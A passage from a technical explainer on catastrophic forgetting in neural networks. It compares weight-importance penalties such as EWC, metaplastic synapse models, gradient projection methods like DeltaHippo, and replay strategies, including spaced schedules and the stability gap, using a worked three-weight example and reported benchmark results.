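where $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts against the new one. $F_i$ is a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix, and it estimates how narrow the bell curve for weight $i$ should be. To compute it, one takes an old input and an answer drawn from the network's own predictions, and measures how fast the log-probability of that answer changes as the weight moves. $F_i$ is the average of the square of this rate. It is large if a small change in the weight would alter the network's outputs a lot. Near a minimum of the loss it also approximates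 the curvature, or how steeply the loss on A rises as the weight leaves its old value.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on handwritten digits, creating each new task by applying one fixed shuffle to the pixels of every image. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. When all the weights were held equally firmly to their old values, it forgot much less but could not learn the second task properly. EWC let it learn new tasks while still remembering the earlier ones, so estimating each weight's importance worked better than protecting all the weights equally. When two tasks were very different, the network used largely separate weights for them in its early layers but still shared weights near the output.

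A second experiment had agents learn ten Atari games in turn. Agents with EWC learned several games, while agents without it never played more than one well at a time. This is weaker evidence that protection alone is enough, because the agents also kept a short-term store of recent play for each game and relearned from it, had a few weights specific to each game, and returned to each game during training.

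### What a penalty on single weights blocks

The three-weight learner shows both what EWC can do and where it fails. After learning item A, the input (1, 1, 0) with target 1, it has the weights (0.5, 0.5, 0). If its answer is treated as the centre of a bell curve of unit variance, the Fisher matrix for A is the product of the input with itself:

$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

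EWC keeps only the diagonal, (1, 1, 0), so its penalty holds the first two weights near their old values and leaves the third free. The learner can fit item B, the input (0, 1, 1) with target 0, by changing only the third weight. It ends with weights (0.5, 0.5, −0.5), which give the correct answer for both items. Ordinary training had reduced the answer for item A to 0.75.

Now suppose the next item is C instead of B, where C is the input (1, 0, 0) with target 0. Only the first weight affects the answer to C, and a spring holds it. If the loss is half the squared error, the first weight settles at $0.5\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. With λ = 1 that is 0.25, so the answer to C is 0.25 instead of 0, and the answer to A falls to 0.75. A larger λ reduces the error on A but increases the error on C.

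Yet the weights (0, 1, 0) answer both A and C perfectly. To reach them, the learner must lower the first weight by 0.5 and raise the second by the same amount. These changes cancel in the answer to A, but the diagonal penalizes each one separately. With the full matrix, the penalty would be $(\Delta w_1 + \Delta w_2)^2$, which is zero here. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) writes EWC with the full matrix and treats the diagonal as an approximation. For a network with a million weights, the full matrix has a trillion entries, so people use the diagonal, which has a million.

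### How well can importance be measured?

Synaptic intelligence, which Zenke, Poole and Ganguli proposed in 2017, uses the same kind of penalty but measures importance during training. At every step it multiplies each weight's gradient by the change in that weight, which gives the weight's share of the fall in the loss. It adds up these shares over the task and divides the total by the square of the distance the weight has moved. While the three-weight learner learns A, its loss falls by 0.5. Each of the first two weights accounts for 0.25 of that fall and moves by 0.5, so its importance is 0.25/0.5² = 1. The third weight's importance is zero. These values match the Fisher diagonal, so the penalty blocks C in the same way.

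Results also depend on how a program computes $F$, which the original EWC paper didn't spell out. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared five versions in a task-incremental test on ten categories of photographs, learned in pairs. Accuracy was 69.5% without EWC, 84.9% with the exact calculation, and 83.4% with the shortcut that is probably the most widely used. On an easier set of digits, the versions did equally well at their best λ, but the shortcut's was orders of magnitude larger. A researcher who copies λ from a paper that used another version may therefore be testing a badly tuned method.

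A worse problem affects programs that compute importance from the correct answer alone. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, point out that the gradient on the score for the correct category is then $p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives it. Its square is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 but only 0.0001 when $p$ is 0.99, so the weights behind an example get less protection as the network gives its correct category a higher probability. The three-weight learner makes no error on A, so this version would set every importance to zero, and learning B would damage A exactly as before.

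Liu and Chang's remedy is to reverse the sign of the network's raw scores while computing importance, so that a confident correct answer produces a large gradient. In a class-incremental test on a hundred categories of photographs, learned in ten stages, accuracy rose from 10.6% with standard EWC to 35.0% with their method. Synaptic intelligence scored 9.1%. A network that knew only the last ten categories, but knew them perfectly, would have scored 10%, so the two older methods had preserved almost none of the earlier knowledge measured by this test.

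Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, traces the fault to a more general cause. The usual calculation weights each old example by the squared size of its loss gradient, so a few badly fitted examples can dominate. In a small network trained with 5% of its labels deliberately wrong, the mislabelled examples supplied 78% of the total importance. Dividing out the size of the gradient reduced their share to 5%. The correction improved performance less than this might suggest, adding 2.0 percentage points on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, cartoons and other renderings of familiar objects, and making no clear difference on a set of language tasks. EWC also still has two limits after the correction. Its importance values are averages over all the old inputs, and they stay fixed while the real effect of each weight changes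 as the other weights change.

### Synapses with several timescales

EWC and synaptic intelligence both need a signal that a task has ended. Synapses in the brain presumably get no such signal, and theorists have asked how synapses that are always changing can hold on to old memories. If every synapse changes easily, new memories start out strong, but later ones soon overwrite them, and each memory's trace fades exponentially. Making every synapse harder to change lets traces last longer, but they are then weak from the start.

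Fusi, Drew and Abbott proposed in 2005 that each synapse should be both fast and slow to change. In their cascade model, a synapse is either strong or weak, but it also has a depth. Strengthening a synapse that is already strong pushes it deeper, where it is less likely to switch. *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) calls this a form of metaplasticity, a change in how easily a synapse changes. According to *Memory capacity of neural network models* (2021), a memory's trace then fades roughly as $1/t$, much more slowly than an exponential.

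In *Computational principles of biological memory* (2015), Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi replaced the discrete states with a chain of continuous variables, the first of which is the strength of the synapse. Each variable drifts towards the values of its neighbours, and the ones further down the chain respond more slowly. A brief change affects mainly the first variable and soon reverses. A lasting change spreads down the chain, and the slower variables then pull the synapse back towards its changed strength after later disturbances.

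*Computational models of long term plasticity and memory* (2017) gives the decay of a memory trace in the Benna–Fusi synapse as $1/\sqrt{t}$, and the capacity of $N$ such synapses as roughly $N/\log N$ memories. If a trace instead decays as $1/t$, starting at about $\sqrt{N}$ times the background noise, it becomes unreadable after about $\sqrt{N}$ further memories. With a million synapses, that is around a thousand memories, compared with tens of thousands for the Benna–Fusi synapse.

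These figures are for random, unrelated memories, and nothing in the synapse measures how a change affects the network's answers. Suppose the weights (0.5, 0.5, 0) had spread down their chains before the learner met item B. After it learned B, all three weights would drift back towards those values, restoring A by partly undoing B, even though other weights would have worked for both. Several timescales make forgetting slower and more gradual, but they don't find weights that suit both old and new items.

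### Weights with error bars

Metaplasticity from Synaptic Uncertainty (MESU) combines the Bayesian argument for EWC with a synapse that adjusts itself. Researchers at the CNRS and the CEA described it in *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks* (Bonnet, Cottart and colleagues, 2025). The French report *Apprentissage continu des IA* (2026) presented it as a method, inspired by biological synapses, for AI systems to learn continuously.

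In MESU every weight has a mean $\mu$ and an uncertainty $\sigma$. When a batch of data with loss $C$ arrives, the mean changes by

$$\Delta\mu = -\sigma^2\left(\frac{\partial C}{\partial\mu} + \frac{\mu - \mu_0}{N\sigma_0^2}\right)$$

Here $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the mean and uncertainty assumed before any training. The first term in the brackets gives gradient descent with $\sigma^2$ as the learning rate, so weights change more slowly as they become less uncertain. As data accumulate, $\sigma^2$ approaches a value roughly inversely proportional to the curvature of the loss, so the weights that EWC would hold tightly also change slowly here. The method doesn't need marked task boundaries, because it can treat each batch as a task.

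The second term is designed to make the network forget, by pulling each weight gently back towards its starting assumption. $N$ sets how many recent batches the network is meant to remember. Without this pull, the uncertainties would shrink towards zero and the network would eventually be unable to learn, a failure that Bonnet and colleagues call catastrophic remembering. They saw it in an older Bayesian method, which could learn new tasks to only about 70% accuracy after 200 digit tasks with shuffled pixels.

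On the same 200 tasks, MESU averaged 91.4% on those within its memory window, slightly more than EWC (88.5%) and synaptic intelligence (87.0%). Its advantage was clearer when the researchers cut image tasks into as many as 16 pieces and mixed the pieces, which made the task boundaries meaningless. EWC and synaptic intelligence then got much worse, while MESU did not. But all these tests were domain- or task-incremental, so the network never had to choose among categories it had learned at different times.

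*Synaptic metaplasticity in binarized neural networks* had earlier applied a similar idea to networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1. Each weight has a hidden number, and the further that number is from zero, the harder the weight is to flip. The method therefore doesn't need to calculate importance separately. But like MESU, it adjusts each weight independently, so it cannot coordinate the two opposite changes that item C requires.

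### Why new categories defeat a perfect lock

Even a perfect estimate of importance would not be enough for class-incremental tests. *Regularization Shortcomings for Continual Learning* (2019) argues this with a minimal example, a linear classifier that computes a score for each category and picks the highest. Category 0 contains the point (−1, 1) and category 1 contains the point (1, 1). The weights (−1, 0) for category 0 and (1, 0) for category 1 separate them. The second coordinate has a weight of 0 in both categories because it is the same for the two points.

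Suppose those weights are now locked, and a new category 2 contains the point (−1, −1), where category 0 scores 1. If category 2 gets the weights (−1, −1), it scores 2 at this point, which is then classified correctly. It scores 0 at the old point (−1, 1), so that point stays in category 0. The weights (−2, 0) would also give category 2 a score of 2 at the new point, but they would give it 2 at the old point as well, and the old point would be misclassified as category 2.

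Both solutions fit the new data equally well, and which one training finds depends on the starting weights. In the bad case, the network forgets category 0 even though none of its old weights have moved. Ruling out that solution requires either the old point itself or a summary of where it lies. EWC's importance values don't contain such a summary. They record how far each old weight may move, which doesn't limit the weights of a category that didn't yet exist.

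### Protecting directions instead of weights

Gradient projection deals with the problem of item C by protecting combinations of weights. When the three-weight learner changes its weights by $\Delta w$, its answer to A changes by $A \cdot \Delta w$, so any change at right angles to A doesn't affect that answer. To learn B, the learner subtracts from B the part that lies along A, which leaves (−0.5, 0.5, 1), and changes its weights along this line until its answer to B is right. The weights end at (2/3, 1/3, −1/3). If the learner learns C instead, the same rule takes the weights to (0, 1, 0), the solution that the penalty blocked.

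The learner can also learn C after B, as long as it moves at right angles to both A and B. Only one such direction remains, and it leads to (0, 1, −1), which answers all three items. No direction is at right angles to all three, so the learner can't learn any further item that it gets wrong without disturbing an old one.

In a deep network, the rule applies to each layer. If a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a table of weights $W$, a change $\Delta W$ alters its output by $\Delta W x$, so the method must store the directions of the layer's old inputs. Versions of this method have existed since 2019. Some prevent all change along the stored directions, and others only reduce it.

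Kim and Choi (2026), in *Hippocampal consolidation without replay in fully fine-tuned networks*, applied the idea to language models with up to 8 billion weights. In their method, DeltaHippo, the whole network keeps learning while a separate memory limits how it can change. The network does not use this memory when it answers questions.

After each task, the network goes through an offline pass that Kim and Choi call sleep. It processes the task's training data once more without changing its weights. For each group of weights that share an input, the program finds the main directions in which the inputs varied and the strength of each, and merges these into the memory. It also stores one number for the average strength of the remaining directions, and the average internal state for each category. It keeps no sentences and never goes back to the data of earlier tasks.

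While the network learns the next task, the program shrinks its steps along each stored direction by the factor

$$\frac{f}{f + \mu\lambda_i}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is now the strength of direction $i$, $f$ is the noise level below which directions don't count, and $\mu$ is the amount of all earlier experience relative to the latest task. Take a direction 99 times as strong as the noise. After one task the network can move along it at a hundredth of the normal rate, and after three tasks of equal size at about a three-hundredth. Directions outside the stored set have a milder limit based on the leftover strength. The program also blocks whatever part of the old categories' average inputs lies outside the stored directions.

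Limiting the gradient is not enough, because Adam then rescales each weight's step. Suppose the safe direction for the three-weight learner is (−0.5, 0.5, 1), but Adam halves the middle weight's step because that weight has recently had large gradients. The move becomes (−0.5, 0.25, 1), which is no longer at right angles to A. DeltaHippo therefore applies its limits twice, to the gradient before Adam uses it and to Adam's update. In a model with a billion weights, removing the second limit lowered final accuracy from 71.6% to 62.1%. The network learned each new task better but kept much less of the old ones. Removing the first limit lowered accuracy to 56.4%.

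### What DeltaHippo achieved

The main test is class-incremental, with the model learning 40 relations in eight stages. The relations come from TACRED, a set of sentences in which the model must name the relation between two people, places or organisations, such as a person's city of birth. In one run with plain fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B answered 97.5% of the first stage's questions correctly just after that stage, but none of them correctly after the next stage.

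The comparison also includes a frozen backbone, where the whole model trains on the first task and afterwards everything stays fixed except the final classifier. These are the accuracies of Llama-3.1-8B after the last stage, averaged over three runs:

| Benchmark | Plain fine-tuning | Frozen backbone | DeltaHippo |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACRED (relations) | 37.6% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| FewRel (relations) | 47.5% | 80.5% | 82.9% |
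| Banking77 (customer requests) | 29.8% | 84.6% | 87.8% |
| CLINC150 (user requests) | 65.2% | 93.1% | 92.5% |

Freezing the network is a strong baseline, and DeltaHippo's advantage over it depends on the dataset. On CLINC150, the two methods perform equally well. On ImageNet-R, an image network reached 64.2% with either method, while two methods that attach small trainable modules to a frozen network reached 67.8% and 66.6%. Kim and Choi argue that freezing works well when the pretrained network already separates the categories it will have to learn. When it doesn't, the network has to keep changing and therefore needs protection.

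To find out why DeltaHippo works, the researchers trained the billion-weight model normally on four TACRED tasks, then taught it the fifth in three altered versions. In the first, they disconnected the memory, and performance on the earlier tasks collapsed within the first quarter of training on the new one. It also collapsed when they rotated the stored directions but kept their strengths. In the third version, each part of the network moved exactly as far as it would have under DeltaHippo, but in the direction it would have moved under plain training, and performance on the old tasks collapsed again. The benefit therefore comes from the direction in which the network moves and can't be explained by smaller steps.

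Skipping only the offline pass after the fourth task lowered performance on that task by 32.0 percentage points and on the older tasks by 2.5. By the removal test, this system therefore needs its consolidation step, and each pass mostly protects the task it follows. Reconnecting the memory later did not bring back what the model could no longer produce, although much of that knowledge was still present in its internal states.

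The hardest cases were near-duplicates, such as a person's city of residence and, several tasks later, city of death. In TACRED, eight relations are followed by a similar relation in a later task. They reproduce the linear classifier's failure on a realistic scale, because the model can assign the earlier category's examples to the later one even while the old directions stay protected. At the end of training with DeltaHippo, the billion-weight model answered 76.6% of questions on the eight earlier relations correctly and gave the later relation's name in 2.8% of cases. These figures were 56.6% and 9.0% with a frozen backbone, and 36.6% and 30.8% with plain fine-tuning.

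Protecting directions alone did not preserve every old category. DeltaHippo also compares the model's internal state with the stored average for each old category, and it counts a conflict when the state is closer to that average than the nearest other category is. It then skips some updates, learns mainly from the part of the input that the old categories don't share, and limits how strongly the model can favor the new label. Without these category records, a model that had learned to identify a person's state or province of residence got 0 of 41 test sentences right after learning to identify state or province of birth. With the records, it got 29 right on average. The records made much less difference over the whole benchmark, where the stored directions alone scored 67.1%, compared with 71.6% for the full method and 35.1% for plain fine-tuning.

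These results show that protection can work well in class-incremental learning without any replay of old examples, which is surprising given EWC's record. They don't show that it beats replay in general. On the largest models, Kim and Choi compared it only with plain fine-tuning and freezing. On smaller networks, they also compared it with methods that replayed stored examples, but those methods could keep only one example per category. All the benchmarks also have clearly separated tasks, and none has more than 15 tasks.

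### What the protection costs to keep

None of these methods stores old examples, but each stores extra information about every weight. EWC needs two numbers per weight, its old value and its importance. At four bytes a number, that is 64 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion weights, on top of 32 gigabytes for the weights themselves. This storage need not grow with the number of tasks, because several quadratic penalties can be combined into one. Synaptic intelligence stores about the same amount, plus a running total during training. MESU stores one uncertainty per weight, but it has to sample the weights repeatedly, which is slow in a large network.

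DeltaHippo's memory grows. For Llama-3.1-8B, it took up 11 to 12 gigabytes after the eight TACRED tasks and 24 to 26 gigabytes after the 15 CLINC150 tasks. In the billion-weight model, each training step took 25% to 33% longer than in plain fine-tuning. The finished model can answer without the memory, but needs it to learn more without forgetting the old tasks.

A growing set of protected directions must eventually leave little room for new learning, as it did for the three-weight learner after three items. DeltaHippo has a rule for erasing old directions as new ones come in, but the TACRED sequence was too short to fill the memory, and switching the rule off did not change the result.

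## How much old material must be repeated, and when?

The most widely used remedy for catastrophic forgetting is replay, in which the learner keeps some old examples and trains on them again alongside the new ones. The amount needed varies widely. A language model can keep most of its general ability if about 1% of its fine-tuning text comes from its original training data, while an image classifier that must tell all its old and new categories apart keeps improving as it stores more examples, until it has stored most of those it has seen. Replay seems to help most while the weights are changing fastest. But even a network that repeats all its old material temporarily gets worse at old tasks when it starts a new one.

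### The procedure

The learner keeps a fixed number of old examples, with their correct answers, in a buffer. Once the buffer is full, each example added replaces one already there. One common rule gives every category an equal share, so a buffer with 2,000 places holds 200 examples each of ten categories, or 20 each of a hundred. Reservoir sampling suits a stream in which the boundaries between tasks aren't marked. Once a buffer of K places is full, the n-th example to arrive enters with probability K/n and replaces a stored example chosen at random, so every example seen so far is equally likely to be in the buffer.

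At each training step, the program draws some new examples and some from the buffer, and the network minimises

$$L(w) = L_{\text{new}}(w) + \lambda\, L_{\text{buffer}}(w)$$

where λ sets how much the old examples count. EWC's loss has the same form, with a penalty on weight changes in place of the second term. Unlike EWC's importance values, the buffer term stays up to date as the weights move, but it covers only the stored examples.

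The target for an old example can be its correct answer or the network's output from before the new training began. Marek and colleagues found that language models forgot least with their earlier outputs as targets, and only slightly more with ordinary training on the same text. This held both for real old text and for text the model had generated itself, which needs no buffer. For images, *Practical Recommendations for Replay-based Continual Learning Methods* (Merlin, Lomonaco and colleagues, 2022) reports that data augmentation, such as cropping or flipping the stored examples, gives better performance with a smaller buffer.

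"How much" can mean the number of old examples in the buffer or their share of the training data. The two can be set independently. For example, a buffer of only ten examples can fill half of every batch if they are reused.

### Alternating between two items

The three-weight learner first learned item A, with input (1, 1, 0) and target 1. It then learned item B, with input (0, 1, 1) and target 0, which damaged its answer to A. To see the effect of repetition, suppose it now goes back to A and then to B, each time making the smallest change that gives the right answer.

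| Item just trained | Weights | Answer to A (target 1) | Answer to B (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | (0.5, 0.25, −0.25) | 0.75 | 0 |
| A | (0.625, 0.375, −0.25) | 1 | 0.125 |
| B | (0.625, 0.3125, −0.3125) | 0.9375 | 0 |

Each presentation leaves some error on the other item, and that error halves each time: 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625. After seven presentations in all, it is below 0.01. The weights approach (2/3, 1/3, −1/3), which fits both items exactly and is the solution gradient projection reached in the previous section. Replay doesn't need a rule restricting the direction in which the weights move, but it has to store A and present it several times.

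As Evron and colleagues point out, this procedure is an instance of the Kaczmarz method, which solves a set of equations by repeatedly satisfying a few at a time. Its speed depends on how much the items overlap. For two inputs of equal length, each visit multiplies the remaining error by the cosine of the angle between them. At 60 degrees, as here, the cosine is 0.5, so each visit halves the error. At 25 degrees it is about 0.9, and halving the error takes seven visits. At 90 degrees it is zero, and neither item needs repeating. Similar items that require different answers therefore need the most repetition.

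### How little can be enough

When the learner returned to A, it had only a quarter of the original error left to correct. More generally, Van de Ven and colleagues argue that a little replay can be enough because learning something new is usually harder than retaining it.

A learner can also save effort by choosing what to repeat. Interleaving a new item with everything already learned, as the penguin network did, takes longer as a network learns more. In 2022, Rajat Saxena, Justin Shobe and Bruce McNaughton tested similarity-weighted interleaving in deep networks. They repeated only a subset of the old examples, favouring categories that the network represented similarly to the new one. On standard image collections, the networks learned the new category about as accurately as with full interleaving, using far fewer old examples. The reduction was larger when the network had already learned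 more unrelated categories.

In language models, even an unselective sample can be small. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, pretrained five models with between 41 million and 1.27 billion weights. They then fine-tuned each on 12 kinds of text, including scientific papers, emails and mathematics problems, and mixed in between 0% and 5% of the original pretraining text. They measured forgetting as the rise in the model's loss on pretraining text. Over 1,500 runs, the loss after fine-tuning closely followed the formula

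$$L = L_0 + a\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1+bp)\,N\big)^{\alpha}} + c$$

Here $L_0$ is the loss before fine-tuning, $D$ is the number of tokens of new text, $N$ is the number of weights, and $p$ is the share of old text in the mixture. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each kind of text. Forgetting increases with more new text and decreases with model size. Adding old text has the same effect as multiplying the number of weights by $1+bp$.

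For scientific papers, $b$ is 544, so mixing in 1% old text makes the model forget as little as a model 6.4 times its size. With α at 0.74, this divides the middle term of the formula by about four. The term is divided by about two for Wikipedia articles and by about 28 for mathematics problems, which are much less like the pretraining text. Bethune and colleagues conclude that 1% is enough to prevent forgetting, but judging by their fitted constants, it removes between half and nearly all of the part that replay can affect. The constant $c$, about 0.05 or 0.06, stays the same however much old text is mixed in. It would be present even if the model trained only on old text, because the learning rate is higher in fine-tuning than at the end of pretraining.

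Repeating old text barely hurt performance on the new task, and when new text was scarce it helped slightly by reducing overfitting. One run needed only about 600,000 tokens of old text, although the model had originally trained on billions. But when the old text came from a very small pool and fine-tuning ran for a long time, the model overfitted to the pool and its loss on other pretraining text rose.

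These results cover only one round of fine-tuning at a time, so they don't show that 1% would be enough for a model that learns dozens of tasks in a row. A model could also forget a particular fact or skill without much change in its average loss on general text.

### When storage is cheap

Class-incremental tests need much more old material. In *Forget Forgetting*, Cho, Moon and colleagues (2025) taught networks the hundred photograph categories of CIFAR-100 in ten stages, with buffers that held between 4% of the training data, a common choice in research, and 80%. They compared plain replay with more elaborate methods that also use a buffer. BiC corrects the network's bias towards recent categories, DER adds a new part to the network for every task, and FOSTER doubles the network's size.

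| Share of data stored | Plain replay | BiC | DER | FOSTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 48.6% | 53.7% | 64.0% | 66.2% |
| 16% | 63.8% | 64.7% | 70.1% | 67.7% |
| 40% | 71.6% | 69.2% | 74.6% | 73.5% |
| 80% | 75.7% | 72.5% | 75.6% | 77.3% |

Plain replay is far behind when the buffer is small, but with a large buffer it beats BiC and comes close to the methods that enlarge the network. FOSTER stays ahead at every buffer size but takes four to five times as long to train. Much of the work in this field has gone into saving storage, but Cho and colleagues argue that the extra training time isn't worth the money, since renting a machine with eight high-end graphics processors can cost over $30 an hour, while storing a terabyte costs less than $25 a month.

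A system that keeps 80% of its data hardly needs its weights to preserve what it learned, because it could relearn most of what it lost. Training a new network from scratch may even work better than continuing to train the old one. With 80% of the data stored, a new network trained on that data and the newest categories reached 78.9%, compared with 75.7% for continued training with replay. With 40% stored, the new network did slightly worse, at 70.0% compared with 71.6%.

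Fresh networks can do better because heavy replay makes new learning harder. As Cho and colleagues enlarged the buffer, accuracy on each new task tended to drop. They suggest that when old examples dominate the training data, that data barely changes from one task to the next, so the network makes small adjustments to its old solution instead of developing new features. Part of this drop may come from the test, since a network with a small buffer tends to favour the newest categories, which raises its score on them. But with all the old data in the buffer, the training loss fell more slowly than in a network whose weights were reset before each task, so at least some of the drop reflects harder learning.

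Their remedy, Weight Space Consolidation, begins each new task with ordinary replay. After a warm-up period, it keeps the 20% of weights with the strongest and most consistent gradients and moves the rest halfway back to their pre-task values. It then averages the weights over the remaining steps. With about as much training computation as plain replay, the method raised accuracy from 71.6% to 74.5% with the 40% buffer and from 75.7% to 77.7% with the 80% buffer. Neither the partial reset nor the averaging helped much alone.

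### Does the schedule matter?

In 1885, Hermann Ebbinghaus published experiments in which he memorised lists of syllables and tested himself after various delays. He forgot quickly at first and then more slowly. Schedules for spaced revision often put the first review soon after learning and then leave longer and longer gaps. Two methods published in 2026 apply such schedules to language models.

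*FOREVER* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) times replay by adding up how far the model's weights move at each training step, because one step can change a model a lot or hardly at all. The distance covered in the first 24 steps of a new task counts as one "day", and the model replays old tasks after 1, 2, 4, 7, 15 and 30 such days. During replay, a penalty pulls the weights towards their values at the end of the previous task, and pulls harder when they have recently been moving fast. The buffer holds 2% of each earlier task's data.

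On a model with 600 million weights, the final score averaged over three sets of language tasks was 30.5 with plain fine-tuning, 54.8 with replay at fixed intervals, 55.2 with old examples mixed into every step, and 61.5 with FOREVER. Training on all the tasks together gave 67.8. The closest competing method, at 60.3, was VBM, an earlier method that also follows a forgetting curve but counts time in training steps. On a model with 8 billion weights, FOREVER scored 50.6 on the hardest set and VBM scored 49.0.

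To see where the gain comes from, Feng and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time, using a single ordering of the 15 tasks in that set. The last column gives the average change in earlier tasks' scores between when the model learned each task and the end of training.

| Version | Final score | Change on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 42.5 | −2.8 |
| Fixed intervals | 40.1 | −5.2 |
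| Intervals in reverse order, longest first | 37.2 | −7.8 |
| Replay only at the end of each task | 40.9 | −6.9 |
| Time counted in steps | 41.3 | −3.9 |
| No penalty on weight changes | 39.9 | −4.4 |
| EWC-style penalty instead | 42.7 | −3.0 |

Widening the gaps adds 2.4 points over fixed intervals, and measuring time by weight movement adds 1.2. The reversed schedule is the clearest evidence that timing matters, because it uses the same intervals in the opposite order and scores 5.3 points lower. The penalty contributes about as much as the spacing, but it doesn't have to depend on how fast the weights are moving, since an EWC-style penalty works equally well. Measuring change in the model therefore explains only a small part of the gain. Storing more data is an easy substitute for it, since VBM scored 42.4 when its buffer held 5% of the old data instead of 2%.

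The spacing also differs from Ebbinghaus's. FOREVER restarts its replay schedule with every new task, so the model replays a task from long ago as often as the most recent one. A person who spaces their revision would leave the longest gaps for the oldest material. FOREVER's schedule concentrates replay at the start of each new task, when the weights change most. That is a sensible time to correct them, whether or not networks follow the human forgetting curve.

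*MSSR* comes closer to human revision because it tracks each stored example separately. Every example has an estimated memory strength that decays over time, and decays faster if the model's loss on that example is high. A review restores the strength to its maximum and slows later decay, even if the model still gets the example wrong. The program gives priority to examples with low strength, replays them at widening intervals, and reduces the share of old examples as training goes on.

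*MSSR*'s main test trained three models with 7 or 8 billion weights on general instructions, then school mathematics, then competition mathematics. The other methods replayed old material at fixed intervals, when the loss became unstable, or when accuracy on old tasks fell. *MSSR* beat fixed replay by 1.4 to 1.7 points on average, and the best of the other methods by 0.8 to 1.2. Fixed replay gained only 0.5 to 0.7 points over no replay, so there was little forgetting to prevent in this test.

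A separate comparison over 11 tasks changed only the intervals between replays. Replaying every three units of time gave an average accuracy of 76.1%, gaps of 1, 3, 7 and 15 gave 77.8%, and gaps modelled on Ebbinghaus (1, 2, 4, 7 and 15) gave 78.5%. Most of the benefit therefore came from widening the gaps at all. Buffer size again had a larger effect. Increasing it from 512 to 2,048 examples raised average retention from 68.7% to 75.9%.

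Another choice is whether to mix old tasks with the new one or revisit them separately. Prompted by how people review old material, Deng, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed this choice in *Unlocking the Power of Rehearsal in Continual Learning* and found that revisiting tasks one after another works better than mixing them when the tasks are less similar. In their tests on deep networks, a hybrid that mixes similar tasks and revisits dissimilar ones separately also beat ordinary mixing. *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay* (2025) moves part of the replay to a "consolidation" phase after each task. The network might see one old example for every four new ones while it learns, then use the old examples it has saved once the task is over. FOREVER's results suggest that not all replay should wait until the end, since its end-only version lost more than twice as much on earlier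 tasks as the full method.

### The stability gap

Researchers usually test a network after it finishes each task, which hides what happens during training. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, tested networks after every training step. One network used replay to learn a hundred categories of photographs, split into 20 tasks. At the end, its average accuracy over all the tasks was 32.9%. But the lowest accuracy it reached on each earlier task after learning it averaged 0.5%. The network had at some point almost completely lost each old task, then partly recovered it. Testing every thousand steps missed many of these drops and gave an average lowest accuracy of 3.6%.

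De Lange and colleagues call this temporary loss the stability gap. They found it in class-, task- and domain-incremental tests, and with EWC and synaptic intelligence as well as replay. It was larger when consecutive tasks were less alike.

A small buffer is not the cause. Timm Hess, Tinne Tuytelaars and Gido van de Ven showed in 2023 that the gap remains even when the network trains on all the old data along with the new. The three-weight learner shows why. It has learned A and now trains on A and B together, in very small steps. At the start it makes no error on A, so the gradient for A is zero, and the first step comes entirely from B. That step damages the answer to A, and only then does A produce a gradient that pushes back. If the loss is half the squared error on each item, the answer to A after training time $t$ (the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate) is

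$$1 - \tfrac{1}{4}\left(e^{-t} - e^{-3t}\right)$$

It falls from 1 to about 0.90 and then climbs back towards 1, even though A was part of the training throughout, because replay corrects a loss only after the loss has begun.

The loss is avoidable in principle. The learner starts at (0.5, 0.5, 0) and ends at (2/3, 1/3, −1/3), and the straight line between these points is at right angles to A, so the answer to A would stay at 1 along it. In 2020, Seyed Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues reported a similar result for deep networks, where a straight path with low error on the old task can connect the weights learned on that task to weights that solve both tasks. Gradient descent doesn't follow this path, because it moves in the direction in which the total error falls fastest.

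Hess and colleagues therefore proposed combining replay, which provides the right objective, with gradient projection, which controls how the network optimizes it. In their preregistered experiments, the combination brought no clear and consistent benefit. The gap remains a problem for any system that must work while it learns, and De Lange and colleagues warn that someone who controls the incoming data could cause such drops deliberately. If a system is used only after training ends, the gap lengthens training somewhat but causes no errors in use.

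### When replay makes forgetting worse

Replaying only some of the old examples can cause more forgetting than replaying none. Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Replay Can Provably Increase Forgetting* for linear learners like the one above, even when the data contain no noise and a single set of weights can solve every task.

Item C from the previous section, the input (1, 0, 0) with target 0, shows how this happens. Suppose the learner has trained on C in three tasks, one of which also contained A, and its weights are (0, 1, 0), which give the correct output for both items. If it then learns B without replay, the weights move to (0, 0.5, −0.5). The output for A falls to 0.5, a squared error of 0.25, while the output for C doesn't change because C and B use different weights.

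If the learner replays A while it learns B, the smallest weight change that fits both gives weights of (1/3, 2/3, −2/3). A is now correct, but the first weight has changed, so the answer to C is 1/3 instead of 0. The squared error on C is only 0.11, but C appears in three tasks, so the total error over the earlier tasks rises from 0.25 to 0.33. Replaying C as well would have prevented this. Mahdaviyeh and colleagues extend this construction to any number of tasks, and show that replaying one badly chosen example can make forgetting persist when it would otherwise fade as tasks accumulate.

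They also construct pairs of tasks for which replaying randomly chosen examples increases forgetting on average, so the harm doesn't depend on an unlucky choice of examples. This happens because forgetting is worst at intermediate angles between tasks, as Evron and colleagues found. When two tasks are very similar, replaying a few old examples restricts how the weights can move during the second task, which can shift the effective angle between the tasks towards 45 degrees. If every angle between the two tasks is above 45 degrees, replay does no harm on average. It also can't do harm if the learner would have forgotten nothing without it, because the old examples then produce no error to correct.

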